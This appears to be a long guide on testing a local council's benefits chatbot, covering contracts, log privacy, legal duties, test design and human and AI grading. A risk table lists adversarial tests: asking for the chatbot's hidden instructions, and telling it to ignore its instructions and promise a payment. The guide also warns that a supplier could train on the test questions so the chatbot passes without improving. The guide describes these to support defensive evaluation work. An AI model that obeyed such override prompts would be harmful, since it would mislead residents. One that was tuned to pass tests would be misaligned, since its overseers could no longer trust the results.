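Even when the model version is fixed, other parts of the service can change. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that suppliers can alter safety policies and the computers that run a model without changing its name. Some companies, including those behind Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, publish at least part of their models, as Vadlamani and colleagues note. The software firm can keep its own copy of a published model, which nobody else can alter or withdraw, but it then has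 to run and secure that copy itself.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, has drafted a standard AI clause that other public buyers can borrow from. According to *AI for Government* (2026), by the law firm Crowell, the first draft, of 6 March 2026, covered change management and performance standards and would have taken precedence over suppliers' commercial terms. GSA published a substantially revised version in June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain that its requirements would pass down the whole supply chain, even to companies that have no contract with the government. The council needs a similar requirement, because it can reach the AI company only through the software firm. PubKGroup, a contracting news service, reports that the revised clause would also require notice of incidents within 72 hours and forbid suppliers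 to train models on government data. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a suppliers' association, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

GSA softened its terms between the two drafts. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version exempts trade secrets from the duty to supply documentation and gives suppliers a chance to fix a breach before the government ends the contract. A council has far less bargaining power than the US government and will probably not get everything in the table. The terms most worth insisting on are notice of changes and export of logs. Staff can test a public chatbot without the supplier's help, but if logs were not kept, they cannot recreate them later.

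The council should also stop the supplier from training or adjusting the chatbot on its test questions. If the supplier sees the 100 questions and adds the answers to the chatbot's instructions, the chatbot will pass the test without getting better at answering the questions residents ask. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells American agencies to watch for the same problem.

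### Using logs without exposing residents

People tell a benefits chatbot about their debts, illnesses, separations and immigration status. These details make the chat logs the council's most useful test data and also its most sensitive. Removing details to protect people makes the logs less useful for testing, so the council has to decide which ones to remove.

Sampling loses the least information. If a chatbot has 3,000 conversations a month and staff read 200 at random, a fault that affects one conversation in 50 has only about a 2% chance (0.98²⁰⁰) of not appearing in the sample. However, a random sample includes few conversations about rare subjects. If only 60 of the 3,000 conversations concern students, about four will be among the 200. Staff who are worried about students should draw a separate sample from those 60 and keep its results apart, so that they do not distort the overall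 error rate.

The next step is redaction, which means removing whatever identifies a person. Software can find most phone numbers and postcodes, but it may miss "the woman who runs the chip shop", so someone has to check. At three minutes each, 200 conversations take ten hours, which costs £300 at £30 an hour. Careless redaction can also make an answer impossible to mark. If a resident writes that he is 68 and his wife is 59, the right advice depends on which of them has reached pension age, so deleting both ages would ruin the test case. Replacing them with "over pension age" and "under pension age" keeps the information needed to mark the answer. Rounding £16,200 of savings down to £16,000 can change the right answer, because it can put someone who is over a savings limit within it.

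Redaction does not always make a conversation anonymous. A mother of triplets in a small village may be recognisable without her name, and British and EU data protection law still applies if someone could reasonably work out who she is. The council should limit who reads the logs. Two or three named officers could read the originals and pass redacted copies to the markers and any outside testers. The named officers should not be people who decide claims or investigate fraud. A resident who asks what would happen if her boyfriend moved in may only be wondering, and people will stop asking such questions if they learn that investigators see them. The chatbot's page should explain, before the conversation starts, that staff read a sample of conversations.

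The same rule can restrict what the supplier's engineers see. GSA's proposed clause includes "eyes off" handling, which broadly means that the supplier's staff do not look at the government's data. This protects residents but makes faults harder to repair, since an engineer may need to see the conversation that went wrong. The council can instead send a redacted example or an invented question that triggers the same fault.

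Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. Data protection law requires the council to delete personal data it no longer needs, but staff need old conversations to see whether performance has changed. Benefit rates change each April, and a council that deletes everything after six months can't compare one April with the next. It could delete the originals after six months and keep the redacted, marked sample for 18 months. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. Rao and colleagues also list logging across scattered infrastructure as a difficulty in monitoring. A council can test whether its own logs can be retrieved by asking the software firm for last Tuesday's conversations.

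Testing for bias may require even more sensitive information, such as ethnicity or disability. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, changed the rules on this in July by amending the EU AI Act, the union's main AI law. Deployers may now use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must protect the data, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They must also keep it from other parties. Read strictly, that could stop a deployer from sending the data to a hired testing firm, in which case its own staff would have to run that part of the test.

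### Staff who use their own AI accounts

The council's logs cover only the systems it pays for, and good results for the official tool don't show how well other tools work. A benefits officer who finds the official tool slow might paste a resident's letter into a chatbot on her own phone and copy the reply into an email. The council has no log of this, no contract with the supplier and no record of which model wrote the advice. The resident's details have also gone to a company under terms that only the officer accepted.

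Personal accounts can also distort a test. If the council compares officers who have an AI assistant with officers who do not, and half of the second group use their own without saying so, the assistant will appear to make less difference than it does. Web traffic records show visits to AI sites from work computers, but miss personal phones. An anonymous survey will probably reveal more, if staff believe it is anonymous. The council should use it to ask what staff use the tools for and what the official one does badly, because banning personal accounts without offering a decent alternative is likely to make staff hide their use more.

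### Permission for outside testers

Charities, journalists and academics who test a chatbot have no contract to protect them. A supplier's terms of service often forbid automated questions or attempts to get round safeguards, and a tester who breaks these terms may lose the account. Keeping to suppliers' limits also slows testing. Wang and colleagues held themselves to 150 questions every three hours. At that pace, asking 100 benefits questions five times each would take ten hours.

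*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. It cites a 2024 proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues for a "safe harbour", under which AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. If the promise is voluntary, the company decides what counts as good faith, which is an obvious weakness. An independent body, such as a university, could decide instead.

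Suppliers have reasons to limit testing. A researcher trying to extract private data looks much like a criminal doing the same, a script that sends thousands of questions can slow the service for everyone else, and a published trick may help attackers before the supplier can block it. Suppliers also have trade secrets, and Vadlamani and colleagues attribute much of the growing secrecy to competition. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that AI companies remain reluctant to give auditors access to their models, and examines how much access each kind of audit needs. These reasons justify care over access to a model's internals and the timing of security reports, but they are much weaker reasons to restrict a charity that wants to know whether a public chatbot gives correct advice on housing benefit.

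The council can offer a small safe harbour of its own. It could publish a page that invites testing, sets a daily limit on questions, forbids the use of real people's details and asks testers to report security holes privately first. It would promise not to block or sue anyone who follows these rules. The council cannot waive the rights of the software firm or the AI company, so its contract should extend the permission to test to outside testers too.

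### Legal duties as of December 2026

Most of the EU AI Act's monitoring duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, and Annex I covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A chatbot that only explains benefit rules would probably fall outside both annexes, but a tool that assesses claims would probably fall under Annex III. The Act would bind an Irish council but not a British council serving British residents.

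The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, on the European Commission's site, sets out deployers' duties. Deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to the supplier's instructions for use. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. They must report a serious incident immediately, to the supplier first. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

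Two phrases weaken these duties. Deployers monitor on the basis of the supplier's instructions, so vague instructions can lead to vague monitoring. They must keep only the logs "under their control", so a deployer whose contract gives it no logs may have none to keep.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, including any data that deployers provide, and to follow a written monitoring plan. It does not require them to send their findings to deployers, which is another reason to ask for incident reports in the contract. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) concerns suppliers' reports to national authorities, but a deployer could adapt the template for its own use.

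The digital omnibus postponed many of these rules, and guides written before July 2026 often give the wrong dates.

| EU rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Deployers' duties (Article 26), Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployers' duties (Article 26), Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| Suppliers' monitoring (Article 72) | 2 August 2026, unchanged |
| Commission guidance and template for monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |
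| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The omnibus did not move the date of Article 72, and the law firm Steptoe confirms that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates. But the article requires suppliers to check compliance with standards that do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, when the rules that define a high-risk system also start. In practice, suppliers have little to monitor under it yet. Other high-risk systems in use before the new rules apply are covered only if their design changes significantly.

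American federal agencies already have a duty to monitor AI. Vought's memorandum, M-25-21, applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow minimum practices. These include testing before launch, and afterwards regular testing and human review, where feasible, to detect unforeseen problems, changes to the system and changes in how people use it. An agency that cannot see a supplier's model or data must still test, either by asking the system questions and observing the answers or by giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. The first method is safer, because the supplier does not run the test or see the whole set of questions in advance.

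An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must review the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it does not bind states, cities or private firms. An American city with a benefits chatbot would therefore have to rely on state and local law and on its own contract.

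## Turning the intended use into claims and test cases

A test is useful only if its results could contradict a specific claim, such as a council's claim that "the chatbot makes no more serious mistakes than our phone advisers do on the same 150 questions". If the council asks only whether its chatbot works, the answer will usually be yes, because any chatbot answers some questions correctly. To write a specific claim, staff describe who will use the system and for what, rank the failures that would do harm, set a pass mark and choose something to compare the system with.

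From here on, we assume the council's chatbot has 4,000 conversations a month about council tax reduction, housing benefit and emergency hardship payments. It searches the council's public web pages, but it cannot open anyone's claim and makes no decisions. Nobody checks its answers before residents read them. Residents can still ring the benefits line on weekdays or read the web pages themselves.

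### Describing the work first

Holmes and colleagues call this step context specification. The evaluators interview the people who chose the system, use it, oversee it or are affected by its results, and read the relevant policies and logs. They then group what they heard into "constructs", named and defined things to measure, and list observable signs of each. For example, a benefits manager might worry that residents will "just believe it". The construct could be over-trust, defined as acting on an answer without checking whether it fits one's own circumstances. One sign would be the share of residents in a trial who repeat a wrong answer as fact.

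The evaluators also write down how the system's behaviour could lead to a result that matters, such as a student never applying because the chatbot told her she does not qualify. Marking the chatbot's answers cannot show how often that happens. Holmes and colleagues distinguish between questions a tester can answer by examining a system's outputs and questions that require watching people use it.

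The results go into a short document called a Context Brief, which also lists what nobody knows yet. In the paper's example of a rail company's recruitment tool, one open question is whether anyone records when recruiters overrule the ranking. Such gaps are much easier to fix if found before launch, while the council can still ask for a change to the logs. Holmes and colleagues suggest that a language model can summarise policies and propose topics, but that informal workarounds and time pressure usually emerge only in conversation with staff. For example, a phone adviser knows that callers say "my housing" to mean any of three different payments, which no policy document mentions.

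*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027; first released in February 2026) sets out a longer method, in which context specification is the first of six stages. The name stands for Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. Each stage produces a document that the next one uses: the Context Brief, a design plan, a plan for running the tests, a summary of findings, a plain-language report for the people affected and a monitoring plan. In the paper's example, a school worries that teachers will defer to a classroom chatbot. The evaluators turn this worry into a count of how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against what pupils are supposed to learn. The paper recommends also recruiting people who do not use AI, since a system can affect them too. For the council, these would include residents who gave up on the chatbot and rang instead.

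Neither framework has field results to support it. The classroom and railway examples are both invented, and Holmes and colleagues accept that theirs cannot replace observing a real organisation. The two papers do not corroborate each other, because the second paper's three authors all worked on the first. Schwartz and colleagues concede that the full method is slow and costly, and that many teams may be unable to carry it out alone. The council could reasonably use the first stage and skip most of the rest. A half-day workshop with two phone advisers, a welfare rights worker and a few residents would produce a two-page brief, which is enough to start writing claims.

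### Listing and ranking the failures

People asked to imagine failures tend to think of the ones they have read about. A checklist helps fill the gaps, and IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a good free one. Version 1.0, from January 2026, is the current edition for chatbots, but AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* still lists the 2025 consultation draft beside it. The draft covered four risks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, and the current edition adds a fifth, bias in decision making.

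| Risk in the Starter Kit | A test for the council's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy (wrong or invented answers) | Ask about the savings limit and compare the answer with this year's rules |
| Bias in decision making | Ask the same question twice, changing only the resident's name or nationality where the rules make no difference |
| Undesirable content | Send an angry message and see whether the reply stays civil and lawful |
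| Data leakage | Ask for a neighbour's claim details or the chatbot's hidden instructions |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts (messages written to defeat the safeguards) | Tell the chatbot to ignore its instructions and promise a payment |

The council's chatbot makes no decisions, so the second risk does not strictly apply to it. The test is still worth running, because a chatbot that discourages one group from claiming does much the same damage as a biased decision. IMDA also recommends asking questions outside the system's job to see whether it declines or makes something up. The best questions seem to fall within that job, so one about Universal Credit, which central government runs, is a better test than one about football.

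The Starter Kit's tests mostly examine what a system produces, so they would not detect that a resident had misunderstood a correct answer. IMDA drew on the Singapore pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies, which makes the kit a fair summary of practice, but it offers no evidence that systems that pass the tests perform better in use. The kit also does not cover AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. IMDA launched a separate kit for agents on 14 October 2026. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that this kit checks which tools an agent used, what information it opened and whether it kept within its permissions. The council would need the agent kit if the chatbot began submitting claims for people.

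IMDA suggests judging severity by the subject, the people affected, whether the system is public-facing and what else it connects to. Likelihood rises when people can type anything they like and when nobody reviews the output. The council's chatbot scores high on most of these factors, which is a reason to test it thoroughly. Staff also need a scale for rating individual answers, so they can decide which failures to worry about most.

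| Level | Effect on the resident | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | None, beyond some annoyance | The answer is correct but three times as long as it needs to be |
| 2. Moderate | Wasted time or effort | The chatbot links to the wrong form |
| 3. Serious | Lost money or a missed right | The chatbot tells a student that students can never get help with council tax |
| 4. Critical | Danger, homelessness or exposure of private information | Someone who has to leave home tonight gets a list of office hours and no emergency number |

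The scale ranks failures by harm to residents, not by embarrassment to the council. If the chatbot swore at someone, the local paper would probably report it, but if it quoted last year's savings limit, it could cost dozens of people money without anybody noticing. A scale that mixed harm with embarrassment would push staff towards the most visible failures.

### Fixing the claims and pass marks

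IMDA advises setting the pass mark before the test. This forces people to decide what they would accept and stops them from choosing a mark to fit the score, such as 90% after the system has scored 93%. They may revise the mark later, but only for a reason that they write down.

Some failures need what IMDA calls a hard gate, a limit the system must meet however well it performs on average. For everything else, a comparison often makes more sense as a target than a round number. The system can be compared with, for example, the people who now do the work, similar products or its own previous version. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* notes that tolerance for error also depends on the use, and is lower in a clinic than in customer service.

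The council should not simply copy another organisation's pass mark. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, sends a chatbot 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies, and by default the chatbot passes if 95% of its replies are safe. It could therefore pass with 80 unsafe replies, although a single failure on a high-stakes subject still requires investigation. IMDA justifies this pass mark on the grounds that most users are well-meaning and will never try a sophisticated attack. That reasoning is reasonable for attacks but not for wrong advice about benefits, which well-meaning residents get by asking ordinary questions.

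The council settles on three claims, using the severity levels above. The figures are judgements, and the senior manager accountable for the chatbot should set them.

| Claim | Test | Comparison | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The chatbot answers everyday benefits questions at least as safely as the phone line. | Staff ask 150 non-urgent questions once each, including vague ones and some in other languages. | Phone advisers answer the same 150 questions. | At most 6 answers contain a serious or critical fault, with no more than 3 in any one group of questions and no more in total than the advisers make. |
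| 2. The chatbot makes no critical fault in an emergency, or when someone asks for something outside its job. | Staff ask 50 such questions five times each, which gives 250 answers. | None, because this is a hard gate. | No critical faults |
| 3. Residents who use the chatbot know what to do next. | Residents use the chatbot, then explain their next step in their own words. | Similar residents use the website and phone line without the chatbot. | At least 80% name a correct next step, and the share is no lower than in the comparison group. |

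Each of these claims can fail. The first could fail even if the chatbot gets 96% of its answers right, because the chatbot must also match the advisers and its mistakes must not be concentrated in one group, such as messages in Bengali. IMDA notes that a system with 99% accuracy may still be unacceptable if the remaining 1% of answers are dangerous. Passing the test for the second claim would show only that 250 attempts did not produce a critical fault, not that one never happens. The third claim has to be tested with people, because no set of questions can show what a resident takes away from an answer. It is included because the study by Bean and colleagues found that members of the public did far worse with the models than the models did alone.

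To compare the chatbot with the phone line, test callers ring with the same 150 questions, which takes about twelve and a half hours at five minutes each. Someone then types up the advice so that the markers cannot tell which answers came from the chatbot. The council should tell advisers that test calls will happen, but not when, and should count the calls that nobody answers. It should not compare the chatbot with an ideal adviser, because the phone line does not meet that standard, especially in the evening. If the council is willing to accept slightly more faults in return for a service that is always open, it should decide how many more before it sees any results.

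### Records that cannot support a claim

The council already has figures about the chatbot, but Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against using such figures in place of a test. Their September paper is about self-driving cars. In California, companies that test these cars have had to report their mileage and each "disengagement", when the automated driving stops and a person takes over. These reports don't support a fair ranking of the companies, because the companies drive different cars on different routes, and the historical reports left out testing on private roads and in other states. Federal crash reports count incidents without the miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to look worse.

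The council's records have equivalents of all the problems that Lin and colleagues describe. Suppose the software firm's monthly report shows that the chatbot "resolved" 92% of conversations, meaning they ended without a transfer to the phone line. A conversation counts as resolved even if the resident believes a wrong answer and closes the window, so the figure does not measure correctness. The firm also chose the definition and did the counting.

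Complaint rates are a poor guide to whether the chatbot or the phone line gives better advice. Say the council received 12 complaints about the chatbot last month, from 4,000 conversations, and 9 about the phone line, from 2,000 calls. The chatbot had more complaints but a lower rate, at 3 per 1,000 conversations against 4.5 per 1,000 calls. The phone line's rate could be higher because it gets the harder cases and because its callers can complain to the person they are speaking to, whereas chatbot users have to find a form.

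Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators begin with the claim and work back to the evidence. Evaluators would write down what they are measuring, how many opportunities there were for it to occur, the conditions, who recorded it and who had access to the data. Lin and colleagues call this an "evaluation contract", meaning a specification, not a legal agreement. They present it as a position, have not tried it out and leave open how well it transfers outside driving. But the underlying argument does not depend on a trial, and a council can check it against its own spreadsheets in an afternoon. Those records remain useful for other purposes, and a sudden rise in complaints is a good reason to investigate.

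### Finding the questions

The best source of test cases is what residents have already asked in chats, emails and calls, with personal details removed and the original spelling kept. Past complaints and successful appeals show where advice has gone wrong, whoever gave it. Advisers can add the misunderstandings they hear every week, and a welfare rights charity can add the ones it hears from people who have stopped calling the council.

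Rare but serious situations are unlikely to turn up in a sample, so someone has to think of them. IMDA estimates that detecting a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers, with 99.99% confidence, would take roughly 10,000 questions, but that many would give only about a 63% chance of seeing the fault. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000. No council will mark even 10,000 answers by hand. An adviser can supply a better test in two minutes by remembering a real case, such as the man who mentioned in the last line of a message about council tax that he had not eaten since Sunday.

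Questions in other languages should come from people who speak those languages. A translated English question is usually tidier than what a Polish or Bengali speaker would type, and it leaves out the English words for forms and benefits that speakers tend to mix in. Staff can use a language model to produce variations on a real question, as IMDA suggests, but they should read each one, since invented residents may be as unnaturally uniform as the simulated patients in Bean's study.

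Each question needs more than a model answer. Take the message "they cut my hours do i still get it". The card for this case might record:

- the facts that the resident will give only if the chatbot asks: she is 34, rents her flat, gets council tax reduction and has gone from 30 hours a week to 16
- what a good answer must include: her support may go up, and she should report the change now
- what would make the answer a serious fault: telling her that her support will stop
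- the web page or rule behind the answer, and the date when someone last checked it

IMDA suggests that a question-answering system may put correctness ahead of completeness, because users can always ask again. This is doubtful for questions about benefits, because a resident who does not know that a deadline exists will not ask about it. The card should therefore list the deadline among the things a good answer must include.

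### The 200 questions

The council sorts its questions into five groups. To find out how common each group is in live use, staff label a few hundred past conversations chosen at random. Before launch, they could label calls and emails instead.

| Group | Share of live conversations | Conversations a month | Questions in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: how to apply, what to send, when payments arrive | 70% | 2,800 | 50 |
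| Dependent on circumstances: students, changing hours, savings near the limit | 20% | 800 | 60 |
| Vague messages and other languages | 7% | 280 | 40 |
| Urgent: eviction, violence, no money for food | 1% | 40 | 30 |
| Outside the chatbot's job, including attempts to misuse it | 2% | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 100% | 4,000 | 200 |

The first three groups supply the 150 questions for claim 1, and the last two supply the 50 for claim 2. If the council had drawn 200 live conversations at random, it would have got about 140 routine questions and two urgent ones. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one, so the last group is small by that standard even in this set.

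Because the test set contains so many hard questions, its error rate will be higher than the rate in live use. Suppose the chatbot makes a fault of some kind, however small, in 1 of the 50 routine answers, 6 of the 60 that depend on circumstances, 6 of the 40 in the third group, 3 of the 30 urgent ones and 2 of the last 20. That makes 18 faults in 200 answers, or 9%. To estimate the live rate, staff multiply each group's error rate by its share of conversations and add the results:

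(0.70 × 2%) + (0.20 × 10%) + (0.07 × 15%) + (0.01 × 10%) + (0.02 × 10%) = 4.75%

The live rate would be about half the test rate, which still means roughly 190 faulty conversations a month if each conversation contains one question. A councillor who sees only the 9% test rate will think the chatbot is worse than it is. The council should publish both rates and explain what each one measures, and it should never compare the 9% with a supplier's figure from ordinary traffic.

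### Keeping some questions secret and the answers current

When staff find a fault, they have to show the software firm an example, and the firm may fix only that example. The council therefore keeps 60 of its 200 questions secret, 30% of each group, and shares up to 140 with the firm. If the score on the shared questions rises from 85% to 97% after a repair while the score on the secret ones stays at 86%, the firm has probably fixed the answers to the shared questions and left the underlying fault. The questions can't be kept completely secret, because every test sends them through the supplier's computers, but the council can keep the model answers to itself. Outsiders can't judge whether secret questions are fair, so the council can ask the welfare rights charity to inspect all 200 in confidence.

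Model answers go out of date, and staff using a stale one will mark a correct reply as wrong. Each April, staff should recheck every card that mentions an amount or a limit, and they should recheck the related cards whenever the council changes its scheme. Usually only the answer needs to change. If a benefit no longer exists, staff should first consider keeping the question with a new answer, since people will keep asking about the benefit for months. Once the questions stop coming, staff can archive the card and replace it with another from the same group to keep the mix constant. Each edition of the test set needs a number and a date. If 25 of the 200 cards have changed since the last test, staff should compare the two results on the 175 unchanged cards.

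## Scoring answers and judging what the numbers show

The council's test produces 550 answers to mark. The chatbot and the phone advisers each answer the 150 everyday questions, and the chatbot answers the other 50 five times each. Benefits officers mark the answers against a rubric, a set of written rules for deciding whether an answer passes and how serious any fault is. The officers will make some mistakes, and the 200 questions are a small sample of what residents might ask, so the council has to work out how far it can trust the totals.

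### Writing the rubric

The question cards and the four severity levels already supply most of the rubric. The rest is a short list of questions that the officers answer about every reply:

- Is everything in it correct under the current rules?
- Do the council's web pages support it?
- Does it include everything that the card lists as essential?
- Would the resident know what to do next?
- If it has a fault, how severe is the effect on the resident, from 1 to 4?

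The first two questions can have different answers. A chatbot that accurately quotes last year's savings limit from an old web page fails the first and passes the second, and the council then needs to correct its page rather than the chatbot. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), three people rated the two separately for a Canadian university's chatbot that explains how to defer an exam. All three gave the same mark for support from the policy documents in 89.7% of cases, but for correctness in only 55.8%. Many of the disagreements about correctness were between partly and fully correct, so a rubric should define the difference.

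An omission can matter more than an error. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, separates omissions that could cause harm from ordinary incompleteness. For the council, a missing emergency number could cause harm, while a missing link to a leaflet is ordinary incompleteness. The card must also separate what an answer must contain from background notes for the marker. UK AISI warns that extra context in the grading guidance may lead an automated grader to mark down an answer that gives exactly what the question asked for.

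### Piloting and marking

Two officers start by marking the same 20 answers separately. They compare their marks, rewrite any rule they interpreted differently, and repeat the exercise with 20 new answers. These 40 answers should come from spare questions and should not count towards the result. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated testing from an international network of government bodies, similarly advises testers to adjust prompts and settings on different questions from those used for the published score.

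Even if the phone advice is typed up, the officers can recognise the chatbot's answers by their headings and bullet points, so someone should remove the formatting from both sets and shuffle them together. After marking, the officers can guess the source of 30 answers. If they get 25 right, they could tell the two apart, and their opinion of chatbots may have affected the marks.

A second officer marks a random fifth of the answers without seeing the first marks. At three minutes each, 550 first marks and 110 second marks take 33 hours and cost £990 at £30 an hour. The second officer should also check every answer that the first officer rated serious or critical, but the agreement figures exclude those checks because they are not a random sample.

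When the two officers disagree, each writes a sentence explaining why, and a third person, perhaps from the welfare rights charity, decides. Staff should not average the marks, because one officer seeing a minor fault and the other a critical one does not mean the answer has a moderate fault. Often the dispute is about the rule itself, in which case staff correct the card and mark every answer to that question again. They should keep the original marks, because agreement reached after a discussion is weak evidence that the rubric was clear.

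### Measuring agreement between raters

Suppose officers A and B mark the same 100 answers. Each fails 15 of them, and they agree on 90.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 80 | 5 |
| A fails | 5 | 10 |

Agreement of 90% sounds high, but two officers who each failed 15 answers at random would also agree on most of them. Both would pass an answer 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and both would fail it 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15), which makes 74.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the officers did better than that:

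kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The grid shows why kappa is only 0.61 when the officers agreed on 90% of answers. Of the 20 answers that at least one officer failed, both failed only ten. Each officer found a fault rate of 15%, but until the third person settles the ten disputed answers, the final figure could be from 10% to 20%.

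Pairs of AI models show the same pattern. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on 90.8% of outcomes when they scored the same answers, but their kappa was 0.453. A rater can even reach high raw agreement without paying attention. The experts in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gave 86% of 1,600 summaries full marks for fluency, so a judge that always gave full marks would have agreed with them 86% of the time.

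Kappa has the opposite weakness when faults are rare, because it can be low even when two officers agree on almost every answer. If each officer fails two answers in 100, with no answer in common, they agree on 96% but their kappa is slightly below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) attributes several near-zero kappas between AI judges and people to this effect. Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that an AI judge agreed with one expert on 75% of a deliberately balanced sample, and that the figure would have been 89% with the natural mix. The council should therefore publish the grid of counts alongside kappa, and should not compare its kappa with one from a sample with a different mix.

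No single kappa threshold suits every purpose, and experts often fall short of the agreement levels set for them. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) set minimums of 0.80 and 0.667 in advance for a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, but its experts reached 0.53 and 0.49. Raters in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reached kappas of only 0.45 to 0.64 on conversations about conflict and project management, even after several rounds of practice. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues consider it common for two physicians' ratings to differ by 30–40% or more.

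Simpler questions can help scorers agree. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how language models refuse requests, two annotators agreed much more on yes-or-no questions (kappas of 0.85 and 0.89) than on scales from 1 to 5 (0.20 and 0.29). Part of the gap arises because the kappa used counts a 3 against a 4 as complete disagreement, and the scaled questions were also vaguer. Still, an officer can judge more consistently whether an answer gives the deadline than whether it deserves a 3 for helpfulness.

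### Using an AI judge

The officers can mark 550 answers in a week, but reading all 4,000 live conversations a month would take 200 hours. Many organisations instead use an AI judge, a language model that scores another system's answers against a rubric. This costs little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three fast, low-priced models in September 2026. Each made about 5,000 judgements, and the bills ranged from about $2 to $20. The set-up can also be simple. In tests by the research organisation RAND, giving the judge one plain rubric worked better than more complex methods, and in several cases it matched or exceeded non-expert human graders.

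Agreement with experts is harder to achieve. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Szymanski and colleagues in which AI judges agreed with experts only about two thirds of the time on tasks that needed expert knowledge. Current models may do better, but in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests the three low-priced judges matched people on about 70% to 80% of yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and health advice.

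AI judges can mark too high or too low, so a council can't assume that they are generous. In the university study, GPT-5.4 marked correctness 0.2 points higher than the human raters did, on a scale from 0 to 2. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the language models usually gave lower marks than people on criteria with several levels.

Judges also respond to features that have little to do with quality. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five models compare pairs of answers with identical content, one formatted with headings and lists and the other in plain prose. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Three of the judges also favoured longer answers, one slightly favoured shorter ones, and the order of the answers hardly mattered.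 Newer versions have since replaced these models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, so the size of these biases may have changed. *CARE* (2026) adds that judges can give too much credit for citations, numbers and a confident tone, so a chatbot that confidently quotes the wrong savings limit could still score well.

Removing the formatting before the judge sees an answer deals with one of these problems. Some judges also favour answers from their own model family, which is a reason to choose a judge from a different company than the chatbot's model. NAAIMES suggests considering several judges, but the council learns little more when a second judge agrees that an answer is fine, because Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges tend to make the same mistakes. They compared the language models with Jev, a cheaper kind of judge that returns only probabilities. On Jev's most confident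 errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too.

### Faults with nowhere to go in the rubric

An AI judge can detect a fault and still fail to report it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored simulated conversations on whether the assistant understood the request, kept to the brand's tone and personalised the reply. None of these three criteria covered losing track of the basket or placing an order the customer had not confirmed.

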